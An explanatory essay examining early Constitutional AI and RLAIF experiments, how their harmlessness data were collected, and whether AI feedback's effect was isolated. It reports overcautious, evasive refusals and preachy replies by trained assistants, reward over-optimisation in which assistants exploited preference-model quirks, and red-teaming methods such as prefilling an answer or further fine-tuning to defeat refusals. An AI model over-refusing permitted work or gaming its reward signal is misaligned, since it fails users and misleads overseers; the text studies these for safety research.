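# What early Constitutional AI and RLAIF experiments measured about harmlessness

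## What were the experiments, and what did "harmless" mean in them?

Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) are methods of training a chat assistant in which a language model, instead of people, judges which of two answers is better. After its initial training on web pages and books, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may continue a request for help with a burglary just as it would a request for a recipe. Developers therefore train it further. In 2022 and 2023 the AI company Anthropic, and later Google, reported that AI judgments could replace human ones in the part of this further training that deals with harm. The assistants trained this way were as harmless as assistants trained on human judgments, or more so.

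The work appeared in four papers. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants on human choices between responses in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That September, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described how crowdworkers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful output, which is known as red teaming, and released a record of 38,961 attacks. In December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept much of the April procedure in *Constitutional AI* but replaced the human judgments about harm with those of a model guided by roughly ten written principles. A team at Google tested RLAIF in September 2023, using an off-the-shelf language model as the judge. The first version of their paper covered only text summarisation, and a later revision added the harmless-dialogue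 task.

### Anthropic's definition

In an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and briefly explained each word. They wrote that a harmless assistant avoids language that is offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext. It politely refuses to aid in dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help. It also takes care when giving sensitive or consequential advice. They added that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and with who is using the assistant, when and where.

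That definition covers failures as different as an insult, a bomb recipe and careless medical advice, and a model could easily improve on one without improving on another. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues also defined harmfulness broadly, to include both various forms of harm to the user and responses that help the user towards harmful aims. A single harmlessness score averages over all of these, weighted by how often the prompt writers happened to raise each topic.

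### Turning choices into a training signal

In one example from the December paper, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer agrees to help and names a made-up app for the job. The same model's revision calls this an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble. A judge could equally well compare the two as candidate responses.

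The judge picks one. The conversation, the two responses and the pick together make one item of preference data. A preference model (Google's researchers call it a reward model) is a language model that developers have adapted to read a conversation ending in a response and return a single number. Write r(refusal) and r(app) for its scores on the two wifi responses. Bai and colleagues read the difference between scores as a prediction about people:

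P(a person prefers the refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(app) − r(refusal)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ, applied to r(refusal) − r(app). Training adjusts the preference model so as to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

If the refusal scores 2 and the app response scores 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the refusal is about 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the judge preferred the refusal and 2.13 if the judge preferred the app response, in which case training pushes the two scores strongly in the other direction. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69 either way. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding five to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss. A preference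 model's score is therefore not an amount of harm, and no one can tell from a score of 2 alone whether a response is safe.

In the second half of the procedure, the assistant responds to many prompts, the preference model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people made the choices used to train the preference model. In April, Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model.

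The preference model only approximates human judgment, so training an assistant for high scores will also produce responses that score well for bad reasons. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and checked it with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit quirks of the model it was trained against.

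The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

total reward = r − λ · D(assistant ‖ starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Anthropic set λ at 0.001. Since D typically stayed below 100, the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and a tenth of a point shifts a predicted preference only from 50 to about 52.5 percent. The April paper says the term might be wholly unnecessary. The finished assistant's behaviour in these experiments therefore depended very largely on the preference model and the choices that went into it.

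In RLAIF, an AI model makes the choices instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, a language model receives the wifi request, the two responses and one of the written principles, and picks the response that better fits the principle. The loss and the reinforcement learning are the same as before. Bai and colleagues used AI choices only for harmlessness and kept human choices for helpfulness, and they call the resulting preference model a hybrid.

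### How crowdworkers made the harmlessness data

The human choices about harm, which AI choices later replaced, came from red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues give the fullest account of the task. Crowdworkers talked with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly, in particular to get it to say offensive and harmful things. They received a short list of example topics and instructions to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic, and write down a plan of attack beforehand. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. Most conversations ran for one to four turns. At the end, the workers rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

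Training then reversed each choice. Of the two wifi responses, a worker following the instructions would select the app, and the refusal would enter the data as the preferred response. The choice shows only which response was worse, so both may have been very bad or both fine. Anthropic dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight, so the data do not distinguish a choice between a bomb recipe and a refusal from a choice between two rude remarks, one slightly worse than the other.

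Workers were asked to choose the worse response so that they could pursue a weakness once it had appeared, and seeing two responses per turn gave them twice as many chances to find one. Another reason was that in early versions of the experiment, workers occasionally found it confusing to provoke harm while selecting the least harmful response, which led to errors in the data.

Anthropic did not tell the workers what "harmful" meant. Ganguli and colleagues call the concept complex and subjective, and they let the red team decide what counted. In April, Bai and colleagues had explained that they wanted to test training techniques rather than prescribe values, and that they hoped for some wisdom of the crowd. This was reasonable for a study of technique, but it left the working definition of harm implicit in tens of thousands of individual decisions, so nobody can look it up.

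Most of the data also came from a small number of workers. Early in the April project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of the data. In the red-teaming study, about 50 of the 324 US-based workers produced 80 percent of the attacks. Anthropic selected its regular workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not filter them for agreement with anyone. When researchers at the company later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The sample mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so it does not give a figure for harmlessness alone, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unusually hard. Even so, an assistant that satisfied these workers might not have satisfied the people who designed the experiment.

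The sources of the comparisons also limited what the preference models could learn about harmlessness. The April dataset held 42,000 red-teaming comparisons from conversations with an early assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that had learned how to behave from a set of example dialogues. Another 2,000 came from a version that generated several responses and kept those a preference model scored highest. The last batch, 22,000 comparisons from assistants already trained with RLHF, covered only helpfulness. The preference models' training data therefore included almost no human judgments about the failures of a fairly harmless assistant, which are the most important to catch once training has dealt with the crude ones.

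### The tension between helpful and harmless

The April experiments exposed a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures running from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percent, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right about half the time, so one that scored well below half must have learned to systematically prefer the wrong response. In the wifi case, a model trained on helpfulness data learns to prefer the response that gets on with the task, which is the one with the app.

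Mixing the data largely removed the problem for preference models. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and larger ones depended less on the exact proportions. But at an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

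They traced this partly to how they had collected the data. An assistant can do well on a red-teaming prompt just by recognising that the request is harmful and saying that it can't answer, which is quick to learn and hard to improve on. A better reply would explain the objection and perhaps even talk the user out of the plan, as the second wifi response tries to. But the workers had kept choosing the worse response, and each conversation continued from there, so after the opening turn the data contained little guidance on what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

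In December, Bai and colleagues wrote that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. An evasive answer declines or changes the subject without engaging with the request or explaining the refusal. After one objectionable question, the earlier assistant could get stuck giving such answers for the rest of the conversation. Whether evasiveness counts against an assistant's harmlessness depends on the definition. Under the April standard, which asked workers only which response was more harmful, a flat "I can't answer that" is hard to fault because it gives the would-be wifi thief no help. Anthropic came to regard evasiveness as a defect because it made the assistant less helpful and less transparent. A harmlessness measure that also penalizes evasive answers therefore partly reflects helpfulness and transparency.

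### Three properties under one word

People who call an assistant harmless may mean any of three things, and each calls for its own test.

The most modest meaning of "harmless" is *harmless output on a given set of prompts*. Researchers collect an assistant's responses to a fixed list of requests, and someone judges them, either one at a time or in pairs against another assistant's. The result applies only to that assistant on that list. If the wifi question is on the list, a refusal counts as a success, but it doesn't show how the assistant would respond to the same question in other words. The April work was mainly of this kind, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they had focused on average-case behaviour and had not addressed the worst case.

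*Adversarial robustness* is how well an assistant stays harmless when an attacker adapts the input to make it fail. To measure it, evaluators give an attacker a goal and a limit on effort, let the attacker see each answer before writing the next message, and record how often the attack succeeds and how much effort it takes. Someone who meets a refusal on the wifi question might claim to own the router, ask for a scene in a novel, or break the task into innocent-looking steps. An average failure rate is a poor guide to robustness because an attacker can keep trying. If an assistant fails on one attempt in a hundred, which looks very good on a fixed list of prompts, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning from the failures. Red teaming by crowdworkers tests robustness to some degree, since people adapt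 as they go, but only against those particular people over a handful of turns.

*Refusal depth* is how far harmless behaviour persists after someone changes the opening of the answer or the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. One test leaves the request unchanged but writes the first few words of the answer for the assistant, such as "Sure thing, you can use", and lets the model continue. Another trains the model a little further on other examples and then repeats the original question. Two assistants might refuse the wifi request in identical words, but under either test one might return to its refusal in the next sentence while the other names the app. In April, Bai and colleagues raised a related worry that their techniques might align models only "on the surface" and leave harmful biases or other tendencies to emerge in subtler contexts.

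These properties can vary fairly independently. An assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any fixed list of harmful requests, and the April paper predicts that an assistant trained too hard on harmlessness would be very difficult to red-team. But if training only taught it to open with an apology, it could still have no refusal depth. The properties also overlap in practice, because an attacker who can write the start of the answer, or who has a copy of the weights, can use the methods of a depth test as an attack.

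## Did the Constitutional AI comparison isolate the effect of AI feedback?

Anthropic's main evidence for AI feedback was a comparison between two kinds of assistant that both learned helpfulness from human choices between responses. HH RLHF (HH stands for helpful and harmless) also learned harmlessness from human choices, while RL-CAI learned it from AI choices. Crowdworkers preferred RL-CAI's responses in red-teaming conversations. The AI choices may not account for all of that preference, because Constitutional AI uses them only in the second of its two stages, and the two assistants already differed before that stage began.

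### From a harmful draft to a finished assistant

The process begins with another assistant, the helpful RLHF model, which Anthropic trained only on human choices about helpfulness. It tends to do whatever users ask, so it answers the wifi request by recommending the made-up app. The researchers then add an instruction to the conversation to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in that response. The model writes in its critique that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then tell it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and it produces the refusal.

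Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each made up of a critique request and a revision request. Many overlap and deal with harm in general, while others target narrower concerns, such as gender bias, help with crime or suitability for children.

A revised answer has the same format as the draft, so the model can critique and revise it again. Anthropic ran four rounds on every red-team prompt and drew a principle at random each time. The researchers also gave the model worked examples because it sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse. The critiques were often inaccurate. In an example about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the conversation suggested a child was present. The first revision still tended to remove most of the harmful content, and later ones made only minor improvements.

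Anthropic next took a pretrained language model, one that has had only its initial training on text, and used supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce the revised answers. The model learns to respond to the wifi request with the explained refusal, without first producing a draft and critique. Anthropic also trained it on ordinary helpful answers from the helpful RLHF model so that it would stay useful. Anthropic calls the result SL-CAI, where SL stands for supervised learning.

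In the second stage, SL-CAI answers each red-team prompt twice. A separate language model, the feedback model, then receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both answers and one principle from a second list of 16. One of these principles is to choose the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. If SL-CAI explains its objection to the wifi request in one answer and hints at common router passwords in the other, the feedback model should pick the explanation. As in RLHF, a preference model and reinforcement learning then turn SL-CAI into RL-CAI.

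### How an AI choice becomes a label

A crowdworker's choice enters the data as all or nothing, but the feedback model can register a close call. The researchers read off the probabilities that it assigns to the answers "A" and "B", rescale them to add up to one, and use the result as a soft label. If p is the probability of A, the loss for that pair becomes

loss = −p · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

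Here r is the preference model's score and σ the logistic function, as before. At p = 1 the second term disappears and the formula is the same as for a human choice of A. For any p between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when the gap r(A) − r(B) equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 points for a label of 0.9. With a label of 1, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from using probabilities as soft labels than from rounding them to 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so answers given an 80 percent chance of being right were right about 80 percent of the time.

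Anthropic also tried a version with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the feedback model writes out an argument before it chooses. This version used the helpful RLHF model, because it typically wrote better arguments than a pretrained model. But once the model has argued for A, it gives A a probability close to 1, and the label no longer shows how close the choice was. Anthropic therefore clamped the probabilities, raising any below 40 percent to 40 and lowering any above 60 percent to 60. By the formula above, a clamped label sets a target gap of at most 0.41 points. A looser clamp of 20 to 80 percent, which allows a gap of up to 1.39 points, helped less. Without clamping, RL-CAI learned to give more extreme responses.

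Clamping keeps which response was preferred but removes most of the difference between strong and weak preferences, so these labels contain little more information than the human labels did.

### How much data each assistant had

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. SL-CAI was trained on four revised answers per prompt, or about 731,000 in total. Anthropic added about 271,000 helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 human-written prompts.

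The feedback model compared one pair of answers for each red-team prompt, producing 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic trained the preference model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning reused the prompts from both sets and added new model-written prompts, 491,142 for red-teaming and 474,300 for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues do not state how many human harmlessness comparisons went into HH RLHF, but the best estimate is about 42,000 to 44,000. The human data came from the period of their April paper, in which they counted 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Their December paper lists exactly as many human-written helpfulness prompts as human helpfulness comparisons, which suggests one prompt per comparison. If red teaming followed the same pattern, there were 42,496 human harmlessness comparisons. The December paper also mentions preference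 models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, without a breakdown. That fits the estimate less well, since the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons add up to fewer than 180,000. If the estimate is right, RL-CAI had a little over four times as many harmlessness comparisons as HH RLHF.

### What differed and what stayed the same

Anthropic did control several things. For the December paper, it trained a new HH RLHF model from the same improved generation of pretrained models as the Constitutional AI models, instead of reusing the April assistant. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and hyperparameters (training settings such as learning rate). The same pool of crowdworkers compared the finished assistants.

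The table lists the remaining differences.

| | RL-CAI | HH RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of harmlessness | A language model | Crowdworkers |
| Starting model for reinforcement learning | SL-CAI, after fine-tuning on revised answers | A pretrained model |
| Number of harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 | Not stated; probably 42,000 to 44,000 |
| Age of the harmlessness labels | New | From the period of the April paper |
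| Prompts behind the comparisons | About 23 percent human-written, the rest model-written | Human-written |
| Responses under comparison | Pairs from SL-CAI | Mostly pairs from an early assistant |
| Question for the judge | One of 16 principles, three of which discourage preachy or overreactive answers | Which response is more harmful? |
| Form of the label | A probability, clamped in the chain-of-thought version | One or the other |

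Every row after the first is a possible explanation for at least some of RL-CAI's advantage.

Crowdworkers found SL-CAI more harmless than the pretrained model but less harmless than the finished HH RLHF model. Starting from SL-CAI therefore can't fully explain RL-CAI's advantage over HH RLHF, and reinforcement learning must have contributed. The comparison between SL-CAI and RL-CAI is much cleaner than the one between RL-CAI and HH RLHF, because RL-CAI is SL-CAI plus reinforcement learning, and the only harmlessness labels in that stage came from AI. It is good evidence that AI labels provide a usable training signal, but nobody knows how harmless human labels would have made the same SL-CAI model.

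Some evidence suggests that the starting point matters little. In April, Anthropic had begun RLHF from a model already trained to imitate a well-behaved assistant. It dropped that step in December because the gains from reinforcement learning were so much larger. But reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the assistant produces. The revised answers were rarely evasive, so SL-CAI could explain its refusals from the start of reinforcement learning, whereas a pretrained model would have had to discover that behaviour by chance. Bai and colleagues say the main purpose of the supervised stage was to reduce the need for such exploration later.

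The difficulty can be put as a sum:

RL-CAI's advantage = effect of the start + effect of the preference model + interaction between them

Anthropic measured only the total difference between RL-CAI and the model trained on human harmlessness labels. That difference combines the effects of the starting model, the source of feedback, and the interaction between them, which could be large. A preference model trained on the old human labels tended to reward evasive answers, and it might have trained SL-CAI to stop giving explanations.

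The human labels mostly concern answers from an early assistant, while the AI labels concern answers from SL-CAI, the model that reinforcement learning starts from. A preference model is more reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and Bai and colleagues suspected that training it on SL-CAI's own answers would help, at least early in reinforcement learning.

In an experiment from April, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on about 44,000 human comparisons each. One set contained only answers from the early assistant. In the other, about a third of the pairs came from that assistant, a third from a version that picked the best of several answers, and a third from assistants already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but it shows that better-chosen responses can improve an assistant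 even when the number and source of the labels stay the same. RL-CAI could have won for this reason even if its AI judge was no better than a crowdworker.

The crowdworkers and the feedback model judged responses by different criteria. Crowdworkers used their own judgment to pick the more harmful response. The feedback model followed 16 principles, three of which told it to avoid answers that sounded preachy, accusatory or condescending. Because principles were drawn at random, those three would have applied to about 34,000 of the comparisons. Other principles asked for a friendly, cordial or helpful answer. The AI labels therefore rewarded a pleasant tone as well as harmlessness. The evaluators, who were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, were looking for much the same thing.

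Anthropic could also revise the principles after seeing what they produced. Over-trained versions of RL-CAI scolded users, or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any red-team prompt. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this, which seemed to help, but they left the crowdworkers' labels unchanged. Quick revision is a practical advantage of AI feedback and was one of the researchers' original aims. But the improvement came from better instructions, which crowdworkers could also have followed.

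Soft labels made a large difference to RL-CAI, but HH RLHF did not use them. Graded human labels would have been possible, because the crowdworkers had also marked how strong each preference was.

### Did more synthetic data cause the gain?

RL-CAI had about four times as many harmlessness comparisons, and SL-CAI had learned from hundreds of thousands of revised answers before that. The sheer volume of synthetic safety data, meaning data written or labelled by models, may have made the assistant more harmless. Testing this would require an ablation of data volume (training runs in which researchers cut the amount of data and change nothing else), which the Constitutional AI paper doesn't include.

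The largest block of synthetic red-team data, 491,142 extra prompts, can't explain the gap between the Constitutional AI and HH RLHF assistants, because every reinforcement learning run used it. Those prompts may have helped both assistants.

The evidence on the rest is limited. Adding principles did not raise the revised answers' harmlessness scores, but that test varied the range of instructions and not the number of examples, so it does not show whether more data would help. Anthropic also trained versions of SL-CAI on one, two, three and four revisions per prompt. This is a closer test of data quantity, but each extra revision had also been corrected further, so the number of examples and their quality rose together.

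The April paper offers a rough idea of what volume buys. Bai and colleagues fitted the accuracy of preference models trained on helpfulness data, that is, how often they predicted the human choice:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Raising D by a factor of 4.3, the estimated ratio of AI to human harmlessness data, adds about two percentage points if the logarithm is natural and about one if it is base ten. The gain is small, but the fit may not hold for harmlessness, where the trends were less regular, or for AI labels.

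The same researchers doubted that more red-teaming data of the old kind would have solved their problem, because a flat refusal is easy to learn. By that reasoning, new kinds of answers and a new question for the judge mattered more than the amount of data. This is plausible, but the researchers never tested it on harmlessness.

Google's experiment offers a further hint because it held the amount of labelled data equal. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took pairs of responses from Anthropic's red-teaming data and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs. The reward models, and the assistants trained with them, all started from the same small language model. Human raters judged more of the responses harmless when the assistant had been trained with AI labels. AI labels can therefore produce a more harmless assistant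 without being more numerous, at least for Google's models and on Google's measure.

That design comes much closer to testing the effect of the label source, but it also changes other things. The model that supplied the labels was far larger than the assistant being trained, its labels were probabilities, and it was given Google's prompt, whereas the crowdworkers had followed Anthropic's instructions.

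### Was a direct comparison the aim?

Lee and colleagues wrote that the Constitutional AI work "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback". This is right about the experimental design, because no two of Anthropic's assistants differed only in the source of the harmlessness labels. Taken literally, it is a little harsh, since crowdworkers did compare an assistant trained on human feedback with one trained on AI feedback.

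Bai and colleagues wanted to see whether the method was viable with human input reduced to an extreme, not to isolate the effect of AI feedback. They could have mixed human and AI labels for harmlessness, but chose not to so they could demonstrate that the technique worked. For that purpose, it made sense to change everything at once and build the best assistant the method allowed. If the resulting assistant matches one trained on human harm labels, a developer can do without those labels, regardless of which part of the method is responsible.

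The reply supports the claim that Constitutional AI works as a package, but not the claim that AI judges harm better than people do. The December paper comes close to inviting the latter reading when it reports harmlessness results "equaling or exceeding" those from human feedback. The package also relied on a good deal of human work. People wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the attacks, and the model that wrote every revision was trained on human choices about helpfulness.

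### An experiment that would separate the factors

The easiest step would be to add two runs. Anthropic trained SL-CAI against the preference model with AI harmlessness labels, and a pretrained model against the one with human labels. It could also have trained SL-CAI against the human-labelled preference model and a pretrained model against the AI-labelled one, without collecting any new labels. The four runs together would separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the preference model and show whether the two interact.

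Isolating the effect of AI feedback would require new human judgments. Crowdworkers and the feedback model would both compare SL-CAI's two answers to each of the 42,496 human-written prompts, using the same randomly drawn principles. Researchers would reduce each judgment to a choice between the two answers, add the same helpfulness data to both sets, and run the same reinforcement learning on each, starting from SL-CAI. Any reliable difference between the two resulting assistants would then come from whether crowdworkers or the feedback model judged the answers.

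The other factors need only computing time, because the feedback model can relabel anything:

- For the responses, it would judge equal numbers of old pairs and SL-CAI pairs under the same principles.
- For the question, it would judge one set of pairs twice, first with a bare request to pick the less harmful response and then with the 16 principles. A third pass could leave out the three principles against preachy answers.
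- For the form of the label, researchers would train on the same AI judgments as probabilities and as plain choices.
- For volume, they would train preference models on a random quarter, half and all of the 182,831 comparisons, keeping the proportion of human-written prompts constant. They would do the same with the revised answers behind SL-CAI.

Each version would need several training runs, so that chance differences between runs were not mistaken for effects, and the same crowdworkers would have to judge every version under the same instructions. A quarter of the AI comparisons is about 46,000, close to the estimated size of the human set. If an assistant trained on that quarter were as harmless as one trained on the full set, the extra comparisons could not explain RL-CAI's advantage.

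## What did scores assigned by models add to the human comparisons?

Anthropic converted the crowdworkers' choices between its finished assistants into Elo scores, which are relative ratings based on how often one assistant's responses beat another's. It had told the crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an equally harmless evasive one, so RL-CAI's higher harmlessness Elo could mean that its responses were less harmful, or only that it was better at explaining its refusals. Anthropic also had models score responses, and one of these scores helps distinguish between the two explanations.

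### The absolute harmfulness score

Bai and colleagues trained a language model to read a whole red-teaming conversation and predict the worker's rating of the attack's success, from 0 to 4. They call the prediction an absolute harmfulness score, because it applies to a single conversation and not to a choice between two responses. Training minimised the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − worker's rating)²

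If workers would rate the same conversation differently, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean of their ratings. If half would give a 0 and half a 4, the best prediction is 2, even though none of them would consider the attack a partial success. Ganguli and colleagues found that the ratings cluster at 0 and 4, so a fall in the average score may mean that fewer attacks succeeded outright rather than that every answer became a little milder.

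The researchers picked 64 held-out red-team prompts by hand, sampled 256 responses to each prompt from assistants at various stages of training, and averaged the model-assigned scores. As training went on, helpful RLHF became more harmful, while HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI, with and without chain-of-thought labels, became less harmful.

RL-CAI's absolute score is the best evidence in the December paper that its gain was more than style. The red-teamers had no instructions to mark down evasive answers, and a worker who got only "I can't answer that" had little reason to claim success, so an assistant would gain little on this score by replacing curt refusals with polite ones. Late in training, HH RLHF's harmlessness Elo fell while its absolute score kept improving. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the crowdworkers who compared responses had instructions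 to penalise. RL-CAI did well on both measures.

Anthropic also didn't train any assistant to get a low absolute score. This avoids a problem in the red-teaming study, where Ganguli and colleagues scored an RLHF assistant with the preference model that had trained it. They acknowledge that such an assistant should score well by design. Larger RLHF assistants were clearly harder to red-team according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. If the absolute score favoured any assistant, it was probably HH RLHF, which had learned harmlessness from red-teamers' choices, whereas RL-CAI had learned it from a model's choices.

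The score doesn't establish which assistant was the least harmful. Bai and colleagues report whether each assistant's score rose or fell, but they don't claim on this evidence that RL-CAI ended with a lower score than HH RLHF. The scoring model was also trained on attacks on earlier kinds of assistant, so RL-CAI's long, explained refusals were unlike the responses in its training data.

The researchers also say that the scores may not be well calibrated, since each worker may have had personal biases about how to use the scale. The red-teaming study supports this worry. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations again and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 for the original worker and the reviewers together, and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to success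 or failure. A score of 1.5 has no fixed meaning, though individual biases may cancel out in a comparison between two stages of training.

### Many responses, few situations

Multiplying 64 prompts by 256 responses gives 16,384 responses, which sounds like a large sample. For randomly chosen prompts, the uncertainty of the average would be

variance of the average = B / 64 + W / 16,384

where B is the variance between the average scores of different prompts and W is the variance among responses to the same prompt. If both equal 1, the standard error is about 0.125 points. Collecting ten times as many responses to the same prompts would leave it at 0.125. Spreading the 16,384 responses over as many different prompts would reduce it to about 0.011.

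Comparing assistants on the same prompts removes some of this uncertainty, because a prompt that is difficult for all of them hardly affects the difference between their scores. The direction of change is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves. But Anthropic picked the prompts by hand, so how well they represent other harmful requests can't be calculated. If none of the 64 prompts was about medical advice, for example, the average score contains no information about how the assistants handle it.

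The 256 responses to each prompt are useful for finding rare failures. If an assistant answers a prompt harmfully one time in a hundred, 256 responses have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one harmful answer. That answer would barely change the average, since a single 4 among 255 zeros raises the prompt's mean score by only 0.016. Assessing the worst case would require the highest scores for each prompt as well as the mean.

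### What the revisions scored

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also used preference models to check the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, in which the helpful RLHF model revises its own harmful drafts. They scored the drafts and four rounds of revisions with three preference models, trained on human choices about harmlessness, helpfulness, or both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision. The helpfulness score fell, as expected on red-team prompts, because that preference model wasn't trained to judge harm.

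The crowdworkers whose comparisons trained the harmlessness model had tended to reward evasive answers, so a preference for explanations probably does not account for the rise in scores. It is less clear how much harm the later revisions removed, since the scores kept rising even though the text changed little after the first round.

The researchers advise taking these results "with a grain of salt" because preference models are less well calibrated at high scores. The four rises in the harmlessness score therefore can't be read as equal reductions in harm. Bai and colleagues had found in April that a preference model's accuracy drops when both responses score highly. Good responses are harder to tell apart, there are fewer of them in the training data, and their scores are close together. On helpfulness comparisons, their final preference model predicted the human choice for 74 percent of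 pairs from the early assistant, but only 67 percent of pairs from assistants trained with RLHF.

The same caution applies to two smaller experiments. In the first, using more principles made no clear difference to the harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which would help reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. In the second, models revised their drafts without writing a critique first. This lowered the scores of small models' revisions but made almost no difference for large models. For a large model, a plain request to remove the harmful content seems to have produced most of the improvement in the score. Anthropic kept the critiques anyway, because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

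### Judging harm and avoiding it

Constitutional AI needs a model that can tell which of two responses is more harmful. To show that models could realistically do this, Bai and colleagues used 438 questions, each with a conversation and two possible responses, one of which Anthropic's researchers considered better. Of these, 221 came from the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Models could already answer well over 90 percent of those correctly, so the researchers wrote another 217 that were harder and mostly concerned subtle harms.

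Pretrained models and helpful RLHF models answered each question as a multiple choice between two responses. For comparison, preference models trained on human choices scored both responses and were counted correct if they gave the better one a higher score. Larger models did much better when they reasoned before answering, and averaging over five lines of reasoning improved their results slightly further. At 52 billion parameters they still did slightly worse than the preference models, but the trend suggested that larger models would match them.

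Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained a preference model on choices made by an AI guided by a single principle, roughly "do what is best for humanity". It detected conventional harm better than the preference model trained on human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The 438 questions measured agreement with Anthropic's researchers, and some of the new ones counted an evasive response as the worse answer. This put the human-trained preference models at a disadvantage, because they had probably learned to prefer evasive responses. For another test, Bai and colleagues selected 254 red-teaming conversations that both the red-teamer and an independent reviewer had rated at an extreme of the harmfulness scale. This excluded borderline cases, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

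A perfect result on such tests would not show that a model behaves harmlessly. In the wifi example, the helpful RLHF model gave a harmful answer, then recognised the harm when asked for a critique. Anthropic used this kind of model as the judge in the chain-of-thought version of RL-CAI, although the model's own absolute harmfulness score rose during training. Conversely, an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" does little harm but would be useless as a judge.

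A judge's accuracy on fixed questions is also weak evidence of how accurate it will be in training, where an assistant can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### Over-optimisation

An assistant is over-optimised when its score keeps rising but its answers stop getting better. In the April split-data test, scores from the training and held-out preference models diverged after about 150,000 samples, which was a sign of over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with preference models of seven sizes and found that the larger ones were more robust.

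They did not consider the test conclusive, because the two preference models had learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and may make the same mistakes. If those workers liked flat refusals, both models would give high scores to an assistant that refused everything, and the test would show no disagreement.

Other measurements in the April paper point to the same problem. One assistant's answers to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in its preference model's training data, where there were few examples. Its helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare successive versions of an assistant on helpfulness, and the gains were much smaller than the preference model had predicted. Much of that gap arose because the predictions were based on prepared prompts, while the crowdworkers compared answers in live conversations.

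Over-optimisation in RL-CAI was visible in stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, an over-trained version rejected the idea as false and harmful. It then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy" exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

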